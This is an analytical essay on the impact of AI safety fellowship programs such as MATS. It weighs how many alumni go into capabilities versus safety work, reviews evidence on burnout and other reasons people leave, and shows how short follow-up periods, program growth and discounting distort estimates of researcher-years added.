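With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, this holds for any *b* above one-eighth. Kidd's lowest estimate of *b* is 5, forty times that threshold, so the program easily meets the condition unless the alumni in the formula differ from the ones he had in mind.

Kidd's estimate applies to the median capabilities researcher, whom he pictured working on something like image generation. A member of Anthropic's pretraining team probably has a larger effect, because they help build some of the most capable models in the world. If each safety alumnus offsets five median capabilities researchers (*b* = 5), eight offset 40. The program would then do net harm if its one capabilities alumnus sped up dangerous AI by more than 40 median researchers would. With *b* at 100, the threshold is 800. Few people would believe that one person could match 800 median researchers, but 40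 is not obviously absurd for an exceptional researcher at a leading lab.

The formula should also include only people whose careers the program changed. Suppose that, of 100 alumni, 80 are in safety and 10 in capabilities, but only 16 of the 80 would not be in the field without the program. If Kidd is right that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, perhaps two of the 10 owe their capabilities jobs to the program, and the ratio is still 8 to 1. If five do, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1, and with *b* at 5 the threshold falls from 40 median researchers to 16. The calculation leaves out any years the program added by bringing the other 64 into the field sooner.

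One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggested that alumni in capabilities jobs may still benefit safety, because people who understand the risks may be more likely to switch to safety work when new evidence appears. The commenter noted that these alumni could also use what they learned from safety research to improve models, but thought the benefit was probably larger. Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys can't be used to test this, because they covered people already doing, or likely to do, work the funder considered valuable.

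### Ratio or speed

The same commenter gave an example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a program adds 500 people to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7 to 1, even though half the alumni went into capabilities. The commenter considered a 50% share very pessimistic for MATS, and the estimates above are all far lower.

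But a program can improve the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers while doing almost no good. If the ratio starts at 10:1, any group of alumni with a lower ratio will improve it. For example, if 900 of 1,000 alumni went into capabilities and 100 into safety, the ratio would still fall to 9.9:1.

The person who raised the subject in that discussion worried that programs might send people into capabilities work and so shorten the time left before very powerful AI arrives. A simple model helps compare the two concerns. Suppose building a dangerously capable system takes 50,000 years of work by capabilities researchers, so 10,000 of them would need five years. Safety work is measured in researcher-years, each equal to one person working full-time on safety for a year. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 alumni at the start.

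| Where the 1,000 alumni go | Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | Time until the system exists | Researcher-years of safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 10 | 5 years | 5,000 |
| 889 to safety, 111 to capabilities (8 to 1) | 5.4 | About 20 days sooner | 9,340 |
| 500 to each | 7 | About 3 months sooner | 7,140 |
| 100 to safety, 900 to capabilities | 9.9 | About 5 months sooner | 5,050 |

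In this model, the amount of safety work done in time depends only on the ratio, so the commenter was right to look at it if safety research by people is what reduces the risk. With 500 people on each side, the field gets 43% more safety work done despite having three months less.

However, some preparation, such as passing laws and setting up agencies, takes governments years, and more safety researchers would not shorten that much. Someone who thinks regulation will decide the outcome may reasonably refuse to give up three months for 2,140 researcher-years. At 8 to 1, the loss is only 20 days, which most people who worry about speed would probably accept.

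The real delay could be smaller or larger than the model's estimate. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so 5% more researchers probably speed it up by less than 5%. But the model treats all capabilities researchers as equal, and an exceptional alumnus at a frontier lab could have a larger effect than it assumes.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Both the formula and the model assume that safety researchers do nothing to advance capabilities. Kidd rejects this, and said on The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to steer models, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract enormous investment.

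Kidd was "50-50" on whether developing the method had been a mistake. He thought someone else would soon have invented it. He also doubted that a delay of a year or two would have allowed much more safety research, because the field was so small and some of the research that followed needed the larger models. This second reason is weaker now. With more than 1,000 people in the field, each extra year before dangerous systems arrive brings more safety work than it would have in 2022.

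A critic in the discussion of capacity building went further, arguing that much alignment research makes current models behave better, and so easier to sell, without solving alignment for far more capable ones. On this view, some alumni counted as working on safety should be counted as working on capabilities. The critic no longer held the most extreme version of this view, but thought that such work might do more harm than good. If a quarter of the 80 safety alumni in every 100 did work that mainly sped up AI, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would fall from 80:10 to 60:30, or 2 to 1.

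Another commenter loosely attributed the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier efforts to draw people into work on AI risk, and wrote that, with those companies counted, the efforts had probably done strong net harm so far. Someone replied that anyone who blames the efforts for the labs should also credit them with the movement that takes AI risks seriously, without which the world would have been less aware of those risks. The person replying also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that today's programs can do little to accelerate it further. This is a good reason to treat the founding of the labs as weak evidence about a fellowship in 2026, whether or not the earlier efforts did net harm.

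A third participant thought it plausible that the overall effect had been negative. They wanted to judge programs by where they send people, favouring those that help others understand what is happening over those that place people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that standard, a safety job at a frontier lab might count against a program, although MATS and Clay both treat it as a success. Clay's 4.5% excludes those jobs, and neither he nor MATS has published a reliable count of them.

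## Burnout, other causes and private reasons for leaving

By MATS's figures, roughly 8% of its alumni work in neither AI safety nor capabilities. MATS has not published where they went or why. The best evidence on why people leave comes from a 2026 survey about stress in high-impact work and a few personal accounts.

### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, described the survey on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It covered people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), AI safety, animal welfare and similar problems. Rodriguez (2026) put the number of respondents at about 80 in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*. In the full interview, Greenberg gave a range of 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway.

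Clearer Thinking recruited respondents through an open invitation on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. They answered anonymously in 5 to 15 minutes. Greenberg's team asked whether their work caused them psychological difficulties, what kind, how serious, and what had helped. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

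The median respondent picked six problems from a list. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common (68%), and 59% had some experience of burnout. About half (52%) said such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have clinical anxiety or depression.

Giving respondents a list of problems to tick probably raised these figures. On the list, 32% ticked loneliness and 28% ticked relationship difficulties, but only about 13% mentioned either when they described their problems in their own words. For fear of death, the shares were 22% and 9%. The gap for burnout might be similar. Greenberg also noted that people use "burnout" to mean different things, from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function.

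### Why 45% is not an exit rate

The 45% combines cutting back with leaving, although someone who moves to a four-day week is still in the field. Greenberg also mentioned no time limit, and the share of people who have ever considered leaving grows over a career. If 10% of those who had never considered leaving did so each year, 47% would have considered it after six years, including many who never came close to resigning.

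People who plan to leave often stay. Donaldson's study of Teach For America teachers gives a rough idea of how often. About 57% of them remembered planning, when they applied, to teach for two years or less, yet 60.5% were still teaching after two years. Even if all of the other 43% stayed, about three in ten of those who had planned to leave by then were still teaching too. A passing thought of leaving should predict an exit even less well than a plan does.

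Suppose 80 people answered Greenberg's question and 36 of them (45%) had considered cutting back or leaving, including 24 who had thought about leaving altogether. If one in ten of the 24 left within two years and nobody else did, the annual exit rate would be about 1.5%. If half of the 24 left, it would be about 8%. Todd's estimate of 4.4% for the 2,000 most engaged people in effective altruism is between the two. We can't tell from the survey whether that estimate is too high or too low for AI safety.

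The sample was also self-selected. Clearer Thinking advertised a survey about psychological challenges, which was likely to attract people who had some. Because the invitation was open to anyone, there is no response rate, so it isn't possible to calculate upper and lower limits like those for the 2024 MATS survey.

Clearer Thinking invited people who no longer did such work, but through a forum that many people probably stop reading once they leave. Greenberg did not say how many of these former workers answered, and he gave no separate figures for AI safety.

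A retention rate would miss much of what he did find, because a researcher too exhausted to do more than half their usual work still counts as one person in the field.

### What makes burnout so common

Accounts from two therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk are consistent with the work itself being the cause. The therapists told Rodriguez, the podcast's host, that their patients were excited at first, then lived in a constant low-level state of emergency, checking the news and feeling unable to stop. They said that the longer people did the work, the more often this stress turned into burnout, sometimes in cycles of working frantically and then crashing.

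Guilt is part of this explanation. It was reported by 56% of Greenberg's respondents, one of whom wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work feels like enough. A senior program manager in AI safety suggested that people burn out even when their hours are not especially long, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work.

One commenter on the EA Forum doubted that AI safety was unusual. They compared Greenberg's results with surveys of early-career academics, which they had found using an AI model.

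| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% of 6,320 PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students across nine studies had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
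| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to work |

The commenter thought long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers could explain much of the distress in AI safety. People in the field might prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering.

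Each row compares two different measures. The academic figure for thoughts of leaving is higher even though it excludes people who only considered cutting back. The academic depression figure counts clinically significant symptoms, while Greenberg's respondents could tick a box for feeling hopeless. These differences suggest that academics may be worse off, but both Greenberg's survey and a survey of postdocs may attract unhappy people.

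Another commenter replied that academia has known causes of distress that well-funded AI safety lacks, such as low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs. If people in AI safety are about as distressed anyway, something else must be affecting them, and the threat of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

Bene, another participant in the discussion, thought this reply was wrong about job security because so many people in AI safety depend on short contracts. Postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time, while safety fellows often have it for months. According to Bene, 80,000 Hours has been collecting something like a census of AI safety careers since 2024 but has not published how many people have stable jobs. Bene accepted that some fellowships pay well and did not claim that worry about catastrophe has little effect.

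Some evidence suggests that the work helps people cope. Several of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that he had not let them say the work had improved their mental health. A therapist who works with people in effective altruism has written that they rarely lack a sense of direction or purpose, a common problem among her other clients. The belief that the stakes are high may also persuade people to change careers and work hard, so a remedy that weakened it could also lead some to leave.

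People who study medieval history or soil chemistry seem to burn out at rates similar to those in AI safety, so concern about catastrophe is unlikely to be the main cause of burnout in AI safety, though it could still contribute substantially. A better test would compare safety researchers with engineers on other teams at the same company, who have similar pay and contracts. Comparing safety researchers in permanent jobs with those on short grants would show how much job insecurity contributes. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

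A two-year contract might keep a researcher who is worn down by job insecurity, but even a permanent job might not keep one who is worn down by thinking about human extinction.

### One burnout at the Generator Residency

In the summer of 2026, the Generator Residency placed people at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace that many AI safety organisations share. One resident later wrote about another who had arrived with good connections in the field and was fairly sure they wanted to make a major life change to work in it. That person burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional career and cut back on safety work they had done before.

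The writer did not think workload alone explained the burnout. They already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and at Constellation, colleagues discussed AI safety over lunch, housemates worked on AI, and people at evening events talked about the same subjects.

This is one case, reported by a fellow resident, not by the person who left. The fellow resident acknowledged that the residency was intense and said they had seen a fair amount of burnout there, but gave no numbers. The case shows how a program could do worse than fail to recruit someone, because this person was already doing some safety work and did less of it afterwards.

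### Moves to other causes

Someone who leaves AI safety for animal welfare or global health may still be trying to do as much good as possible. Nobody has published how many alumni make this move.

The 2025 MATS survey data could not show whether alumni had left to work on other causes. The published analysis records only whether each respondent worked at an AI safety organisation or a frontier lab, in government or in academia, so an alumnus at a global health charity would look the same as one who was unemployed. It also treats a blank answer as a "no", so someone who skipped the question about employers would appear to have left the field.

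Some alumni consider changing roles within AI safety rather than leaving it. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was considering a move into AI governance, which seemed to lack people with technical knowledge. Another planned to finish a project and then decide whether to leave technical research for something like grantmaking or helping run a program like MATS.

### Losing conviction

People can also leave because they stop believing that AI is dangerous or that their work will help. Of Greenberg's respondents, 29% reported hopelessness or depression. The therapists Rodriguez interviewed said some patients became hopeless when they realised the problem was harder than they had expected. Rodriguez also described people who believe the stakes are enormous but worry that they might be wrong about AI and wasting their careers.

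Alumni who become convinced that the risk is small may have good reasons, which the program might want to hear. Those who conclude that nothing can be done may still come back when they see something useful to do. The MATS alumnus who began to doubt their impact after years of applications seems closer to the second group.

Some people leave a job because they no longer trust their employer. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had resigned publicly in one week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". The reasons varied, but Tech Brew identified ethical concerns as a common theme. These were well-known staff at frontier labs, so their resignations are weak evidence of how often typical fellowship alumni resign for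 such reasons. People who resign this way may also stay in the field, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

The therapists also told Rodriguez that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends who disagreed with them about questions such as whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. Someone in that position might leave only the community or only the job.

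### Poor fit and poor management

The MATS alumnus who felt they had no place in the AI safety community also said that the fellowship had slowed their interest and involvement, though they did not blame MATS alone. Another alumnus called MATS one of the most significant events of their life and rated it positive "on all counts except socially".

About 15% of respondents to that survey, or 11 people, said they had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about, such as a mentor or a research collaborator. In Todd's samples, people with few ties to the community were the most likely to drop out. MATS has not published whether the 11 were less likely than other respondents to still be in the field, and 11 people would be too few to show clearly whether the same pattern holds for its alumni.

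Several Generator residents were surprised by how badly some senior colleagues managed everyday collaboration. Expectations were unclear, and people forgot tasks that weren't urgent. The resident who reported this suggested that a field preoccupied with emergencies may reward people who handle them well and give less attention to routine management.

People who arrive in mid-career may notice these faults more, because they have worked elsewhere. They can also face prejudice. Someone who moved into AI safety after more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid for the field, and objected that public health staff often have to tackle new problems with too little information. If experienced people leave because no one makes good use of their experience, better mental health support won't bring them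 back.

### Family and place

The MATS alumnus with years of failed applications had been looking for any safety job that would "work with my constraints". They did not say what the constraints were, but family and location are common ones. Many jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and a partner may be unable or unwilling to move.

Having children can also conflict with working long hours. Rodriguez said that part of her had wanted to work 80-hour weeks because that seemed the most moral choice, and that she had to come to terms with giving this up when she decided to become a mother. She has kept working on the same problems. Others in her position might choose a less demanding job or decide not to have children. Most fellows are in their twenties, so many have yet to make these decisions.

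Moving away from the Bay Area might relieve one person's exhaustion but make another lose touch with the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, said that on some visits to the Bay Area he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI. Several of his respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. But a man who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia said he got so little understanding from the people around him that it was hard to think about AI safety at all.

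The Generator resident who described the burnout was planning a study of these pressures for autumn 2026 through SPAR, a mentorship program. The team intends to interview people in AI safety and, where possible, their partners, parents, old friends and former colleagues. Relatives may notice changes that colleagues miss. But the study is about how the work affects relationships, so it will not show how many people leave because of those effects.

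### No program has published counts by reason

No AI safety program appears to have published exit interviews or a count of its alumni's reasons for leaving. The closest substitute is *Retention in EA*, the series that compared effective altruism with vegetarianism. It also summarises interviews about why people stay or leave. According to the series, the main reasons for leaving were being unable to contribute, poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events such as moving or having a child, and burnout or poor mental health. People stayed mainly for their friends, career benefits, a wish to have an impact, responsibility or recognition, and the chance to learn.

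The list is useful for designing a questionnaire, but it covers reasons for leaving a community rather than a field of work, and it gives no percentages. Loss of belief in the cause is not among the main reasons listed, but that does not show it is rare in AI safety, where people disagree sharply about how large the risk is.

Most people have several reasons for leaving, which makes the reasons hard to count. Suppose four people leave the field. Three had a grant that was about to end, three were burned out, and two had a partner with a job in another city. Asked for their main reason, two say burnout and two say their partner's job. Counting only the main reasons would miss the lack of stable work, which contributed to three of the four exits. A program that wants to know what to change should ask people for every reason that mattered and whether they would have stayed if each problem had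 been solved.

### Remedies

The best-documented remedy among people in these fields is a group program run by the charity Rethink Wellbeing and led by trained peers. It uses methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The charity's operations lead wrote in 2026 that results from earlier groups suggested participants could gain four to eight productive hours a week.

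That would be a large gain, but the operations lead did not mention a comparison group. People tend to sign up for help when things are going badly, and some would have improved anyway. The earlier participants also came from effective altruism more broadly. The charity plans to make AI safety one of its main priorities for a new group in November 2026, and the places are free.

Greenberg's respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to call these the most helpful things they had done. However, the respondents chose their own remedies, and Greenberg's team did not track whether they stayed in their jobs. He also recommends techniques from his own self-help book, which went on sale the day the podcast came out. His suggestions include relying on a few trusted news sources and getting help at the first signs of exhaustion, but he reported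 no trial of either in this group.

A shortage of therapists and coaches may not be the main obstacle to getting help. One coach who has worked with the effective altruism community for nearly five years counted 80 providers in a directory for the community, but had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside its conferences. Another person who used such directories to look for a therapist did not find them very helpful.

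Nobody has tested whether any of these remedies keeps people in AI safety. A trial would need many participants because few people leave in any one year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the annual exit rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need to assign about 430 people to a remedy and another 430 to a comparison group. Those 860 people would be most of the field if it still has only about 1,100. A smaller trial could measure burnout or working hours, but would not settle whether fewer people left.

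## How short follow-up distorts estimates of a program's impact

Suppose 80% of a program's alumni are in the field a year after it ends. Over the next ten years, the program could add eight years of safety work per person, or less than one. That depends on how long people stay and what they would have done otherwise, neither of which a one-year count measures.

### Impact in researcher-years

A program's impact per alumnus is the number of researcher-years its alumni do, minus the number the same people would have done without it:

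Impact = the sum, for t = 1 to T, of w(t) × (R(t) − N(t))

R(t), the retention curve, is the share of alumni doing safety work in year *t*. N(t) is the share of the same people who would have been doing it that year if the program had never run. T is the horizon, the number of years counted. The weight w(t) is 1 unless someone values later work more or less than current work.

Suppose 80%, 70% and 60% of a program's alumni work in the field in the first, second and third years. Without the program, 30%, 35% and 40% would have done so, since some would have found their own way in. The alumni average 2.1 researcher-years each over the three years (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6), but the program added only 1.05 of those (0.5 + 0.35 + 0.2).

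A first-year count supplies one number in this sum, the 80% of alumni in the field in year 1. To show how much the later years matter, the table gives the researcher-years per alumnus at different rates of leaving after year 1. It assumes for now that N(t) is zero, meaning that nobody would have entered the field without the program.

| Horizon | Nobody else leaves | 5% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
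|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 16.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

If 20% of the remaining alumni leave each year, alumni spend an average of 3.6 years in the field over ten years (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on). An organiser who followed up after one year and assumed that nobody else left would overestimate the average time in the field by 23% over three years. The estimate would be more than twice the correct figure over ten years and about four times over twenty.

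These exit rates are constant, but the longer studies of pledgers and teachers found that exits slow down. Suppose 20% of those in the field leave during the second year, 10% during the third and 5% in each later year. The ten-year total is then 5.3. Someone who followed the cohort for only two years and assumed the 20% exit rate would continue would get 3.6, about a third too low. A very short follow-up therefore overstates impact if the analyst ignores exits, and a slightly longer one can understate it if the analyst projects the early exit rate forward.

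### Horizons and AI timelines

Exits matter less if AI takes over safety research, or causes a catastrophe, within a few years, as some people expect. If only the next two years count, the three columns of the table give 1.6, 1.56 and 1.44, so the worst case is about 10% below the best.

A short horizon also favours programs that place people quickly. In 2021, 80,000 Hours paused its sourcing service, which sends employers lists of promising candidates, because it seemed less cost-effective than career advice. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because its staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon (80,000 Hours, 2025).

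In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter expected AI to outperform the best human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into programs for beginners. Someone replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially when AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. How long alumni have to contribute may depend on their type of work. If AI automates most technical research by 2028 but governments still need human advisers, alumni of a policy program would have longer to contribute than alumni of a research fellowship.

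Few people are certain about their horizon, and long horizons have a large effect on an average. Suppose someone thinks horizons of three and ten years are equally likely. If nobody leaves after year 1, the expected total is 5.2 researcher-years per alumnus. If 20% leave each year, it is 2.8. Ignoring exits would overstate the total by almost 90%, even with a 50% chance that only three years matter.

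### A yearly discount

Instead of choosing a fixed end date, an analyst can give each year less weight than the one before. Estimates for AI Safety Camp show how much difference this makes. In a comment on Arb's assessment of the camp, Holton assumed that each recruit would do ten years of research, which gave 333 researcher-years per $1 million at $30,000 per recruit.

A reader thought this estimate was much too optimistic compared with the model Holton had used as a benchmark, which treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. Holton recalculated with that discount, which makes ten consecutive years of research worth about 4.5 years done today (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). He also assumed that only half of the recruits would become scientists and left out the work of the rest, which reduced the estimate to about 75 researcher-years per $1 million. He added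 that the true figure would be lower because new recruits take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve it.

In the recalculation, every recruit still works for all ten years. The next table adds exits, starting from one person who is in the field in year 1.

| Annual exit rate | Ten years, no discount | Ten years, 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 3.9 |
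| 20% | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Holton's 75 would fall to about 46 with a 20% annual exit rate and to about 66 with a 5% rate. Exits and discounting have the same mathematical effect, since either one at 20% makes each year count for 0.8 as much as the year before. Ignoring a 20% exit rate overstates the total by a factor of 2.2 without a discount but only 1.6 with one.

The 20% comes from a 2023 model for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which applied the model to four programs, new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early can influence a field much more than those who arrive later. The paper describes even 30% as plausible. It also acknowledges an opposing view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which will exist only later.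 On that view, exits matter more. If research became 20% more valuable each year, ignoring a 20% annual exit rate would overstate a ten-year total by a factor of three.

The model covers up to 60 years. For each year, it multiplies a participant's expected research time by factors for job type, ability, choice of topic, productivity, the time discount and the probability that they are still in the AI profession. It then adds up the years and subtracts the total expected without the program. The probability of staying covers AI in general, so a safety researcher who moved to pretraining would still count as having stayed, although the factor for topic could capture the change.

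Accounting for productivity, staying in the field and discounting together cut the estimated benefit by a factor of about 20 for a university student group, 50 for a summer course and for a scheme of undergraduate stipends, and 70 for a program for high school students. Discounting probably caused most of the reduction. An undergraduate who starts research in two years and never leaves before year 60 does 58 years of work, but at a 20% annual discount rate those years are worth about 2.9 years of work today, a 20-fold reduction. If the person starts in year 8, after a PhD, the reduction is almost 70-fold. At that discount rate, whether anyone is still in the field in year 25 hardly affects the estimate.

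The discount rate can also change which program looks best. The student group ranked first of the four at very high discount rates and tied for last at very low ones, because some of its members were PhD students already doing research.

### How growth hides exits

When a program grows, most of its alumni are recent and have had little time to leave the field. Suppose a fellowship has run four times, doubling in size each time, and 20% of each cohort's remaining members leave the field every year, starting with the first year.

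| Years since the program | Alumni | Still in the field | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 41% |
| 3 | 60 | 31 | 51% |
| 2 | 120 | 77 | 64% |
| 1 | 240 | 192 | 80% |
| **All** | **450** | **312** | **69%** |

Across all cohorts, 69% of alumni are still in the field, but only 41% of the oldest cohort are. The overall rate is higher mainly because more than half of the alumni finished one year ago, and 80% of those are still in the field.

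The pooled rate also changes very little as long as the growth continues. If the next cohort has 480 people, the rate a year later is 68%. If the program stops growing and admits 240 people in each of the next two years, the rate falls to 64% and then 59%. An observer might conclude that alumni had begun leaving faster, even though their annual exit rate stayed at 20%.

MATS has also grown quickly. About two-thirds of its 446 alumni by the end of 2025 had finished after summer 2023. Its 80% figure excludes the newest alumni but still combines cohorts of different ages.

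Two very different histories could produce that 80% figure. In the first, about a fifth of the alumni never found safety work and nobody else has left. If nobody left later either, the average alumnus would do 8.0 researcher-years over ten years. In the second, everyone found safety work and 11.5% of those still in the field left each year. That exit rate would produce 80% if about 96 of the 350 alumni had been out of the program for three years, 60 for two and the rest for a little over one. About 69% of the oldest group would still be in the field, and the average alumnus would do 5.4 researcher-years over ten years if exits continued at that rate. The truth is presumably a mixture of the two, and breaking the 80% down by cohort would help a lot in showing which history is closer.

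### People who enter late or come back

A short follow-up can also miss safety work that has not started yet. Suppose 50 of 100 alumni enter the field immediately, and another 20 enter five years later, after a PhD in an unrelated subject. Each year, 10% of the people in the field leave.

| Year | Entered at once | Entered after a PhD | Total in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
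| 6 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 19 | 13 | 32 |

If you followed this group for five years and extended the curve, you would estimate 326 researcher-years over ten years. The actual total is 408, because the late entrants contribute another 82. A 20% discount reduces the late entrants' share of the total from a fifth to a tenth, and with a five-year horizon they contribute nothing.

Not all of those 82 researcher-years would be due to the program. Someone who enters AI safety five years after a course may have entered because of a PhD supervisor or the news. Entry becomes harder to attribute to the program as the delay grows.

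Reporting delays have a similar effect. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board in 2024 and 40 in 2025. It thought its records understated the number of placements by up to a factor of three, partly because of the time it takes to hear about them. The fall from 142 to 40 is therefore weak evidence that the job board had become less useful, especially as 2025 was not yet over.

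People who return to the field cause a different error. Suppose again that 80% of alumni are in the field in year 1. Each year, 15% of those in the field leave, and 10% of those outside it move in or come back. The share in the field is 80%, 70% and 62.5% in the first three years, which looks like a steady net loss of about 12% a year. Projecting that loss would leave 25% in the field by year 10, but the true figure would be 43%, because the share levels off at 40%, where as many people arrive each year as leave.

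Over ten years, these alumni do 5.5 researcher-years of work each, compared with the projected 4.8. A study that recorded only first exits, and not returns or late entries, would count 4.3.

### Programs that only bring entry forward

Some programs mainly help people start sooner. For example, an alumnus might enter the field now instead of in two years, and stay until the horizon either way.

| Horizon | Years in the field with the program | Years without it | Gain |
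|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 years | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The gain is two years however long the alumnus stays in the field. An organiser who credited the program with the whole career would overstate its impact by half over three years and by a factor of ten over twenty. Following alumni for longer makes this error larger, because a retention rate doesn't measure what people would have done without the program.

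Two extra years of work per person is also close to the most that such a program can achieve. If people leave after a certain number of years in the field, someone who starts two years earlier will tend to leave earlier too. With a 5% annual exit rate, starting two years earlier adds 1.3 researcher-years per person over ten years, and with a 20% rate it adds 0.3. Someone who burns out after four years will do four years of work with or without the program, only earlier with it.

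Doing the work sooner still has value to anyone who discounts the future. With a 20% annual discount and no exits, the first two years of a ten-year career account for 40% of its value (1.8 of 4.5 discounted years), compared with 20% without a discount. A funder who expects powerful AI soon therefore has more reason to pay to have the work done sooner.

BlueDot's 2022 course probably brought some people into the field sooner and recruited others who would not otherwise have entered. If the 85 people who already wanted a safety career each entered two years sooner because of the course, and the other 20 would never have entered without it, the gain over ten years is at most 370 researcher-years (85 × 2 + 20 × 10). Crediting the course with ten years for all 105 would give 1,050. The 20 would account for more than half of the gain, although they are less than a fifth of the people. The two-year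 figure is invented, because BlueDot did not estimate how much sooner the 85 entered.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* quotes a grantmaker who said that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made them useful much sooner, but that they "probably would've eventually found" their way into AI governance anyway. A program could ask all its alumni when they think they would have entered the field without it, though they are unlikely to know exactly and may give too much credit to a program they liked.

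### Career length in recent estimates

Neither the estimates published in 2026 nor the earlier ones from the Center for AI Safety and Holton use measured exit rates. The table compares how each sets career length.

| Estimate | Years of work | People leaving the field | Allowance for what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety model, 2023 | Up to 60, discounted by 20% a year | A falling probability of staying in AI | Subtracts a full forecast without the program |
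| Holton, 2024 | 10, later discounted by 20% a year | None | Counts only people the camp brought into the field |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | "Careers", with no length | Mentioned in a note but left out | 10% of alumni in the field |
| Student's calculator, 2026 | 3.6 | None before AGI | 30% of the work |

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers in AI safety. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety jobs, and the estimate assumes that its courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field. In a note, 80,000 Hours says that a full calculation would account for alumni who take jobs later and those who eventually leave, but that 100 is a reasonable approximation.

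That may be true of the number of people, but the amount of work they do also depends on how long they stay. Over ten years, 100 people would do 1,000 researcher-years of work if nobody left, about 800 with a 5% annual exit rate and about 450 with a 20% rate. BlueDot may also have changed when people entered the field rather than whether they did. If all 1,000 would have joined anyway and a course brought them in six months sooner, the gain would be at most 500 researcher-years.

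*The case for AI safety capacity building work* makes the most optimistic assumption about career length, that a recruit will do safety work "for the rest of their life". Its simplest argument compares doing the work yourself with spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do it. If both have 40 working years left, recruiting the friend nearly doubles the recruiter's impact. If the friend leaves after five years, it adds only an eighth. The post, written by a grantmaker, calls this argument the naive case and lists other conditions it depends on, such as how easily people can persuade others as talented as themselves, but not how long the friend stays.

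*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, posted in 2026 by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a calculator that ends a career when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because it assumes safety work after that is either unnecessary or too late. Someone who graduates in May 2029 and expects AGI in 2033 has about 3.6 working years. Because new researchers produce less, the calculator counts the first two years at 0.3 of an average researcher's output and the remaining 1.6 at 0.7, for a total of 1.7 researcher-years.

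With a 20% annual exit rate after the first year, the weighted total would fall from 1.7 to about 1.2. This is a 30% drop, compared with 24% for the unweighted total, because people leave just as they become more productive. An unweighted count of researcher-years therefore probably understates the effect of losing experienced people.

The 2033 date is unreliable. The student thought it came from a January 2026 forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group replied that no such forecast existed and that its actual forecast, from January 2023, was quite outdated. The post also gave the group's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources and help write the post, warned that other numbers could be wrong and recommended that users enter their own. The method of ending the career at a chosen date still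 works with a better date.

### Fixed cohorts

A program can avoid the distortion from growth by making a fixed list of everyone who starts on a given date and keeping them all in the denominator, including people who drop out or stop answering emails. The program then measures each cohort's retention at the same points, such as one, two, three and five years after it finishes, and publishes the cohort's size with each rate. In the example of the growing fellowship, this would show 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% instead of a single 69%.

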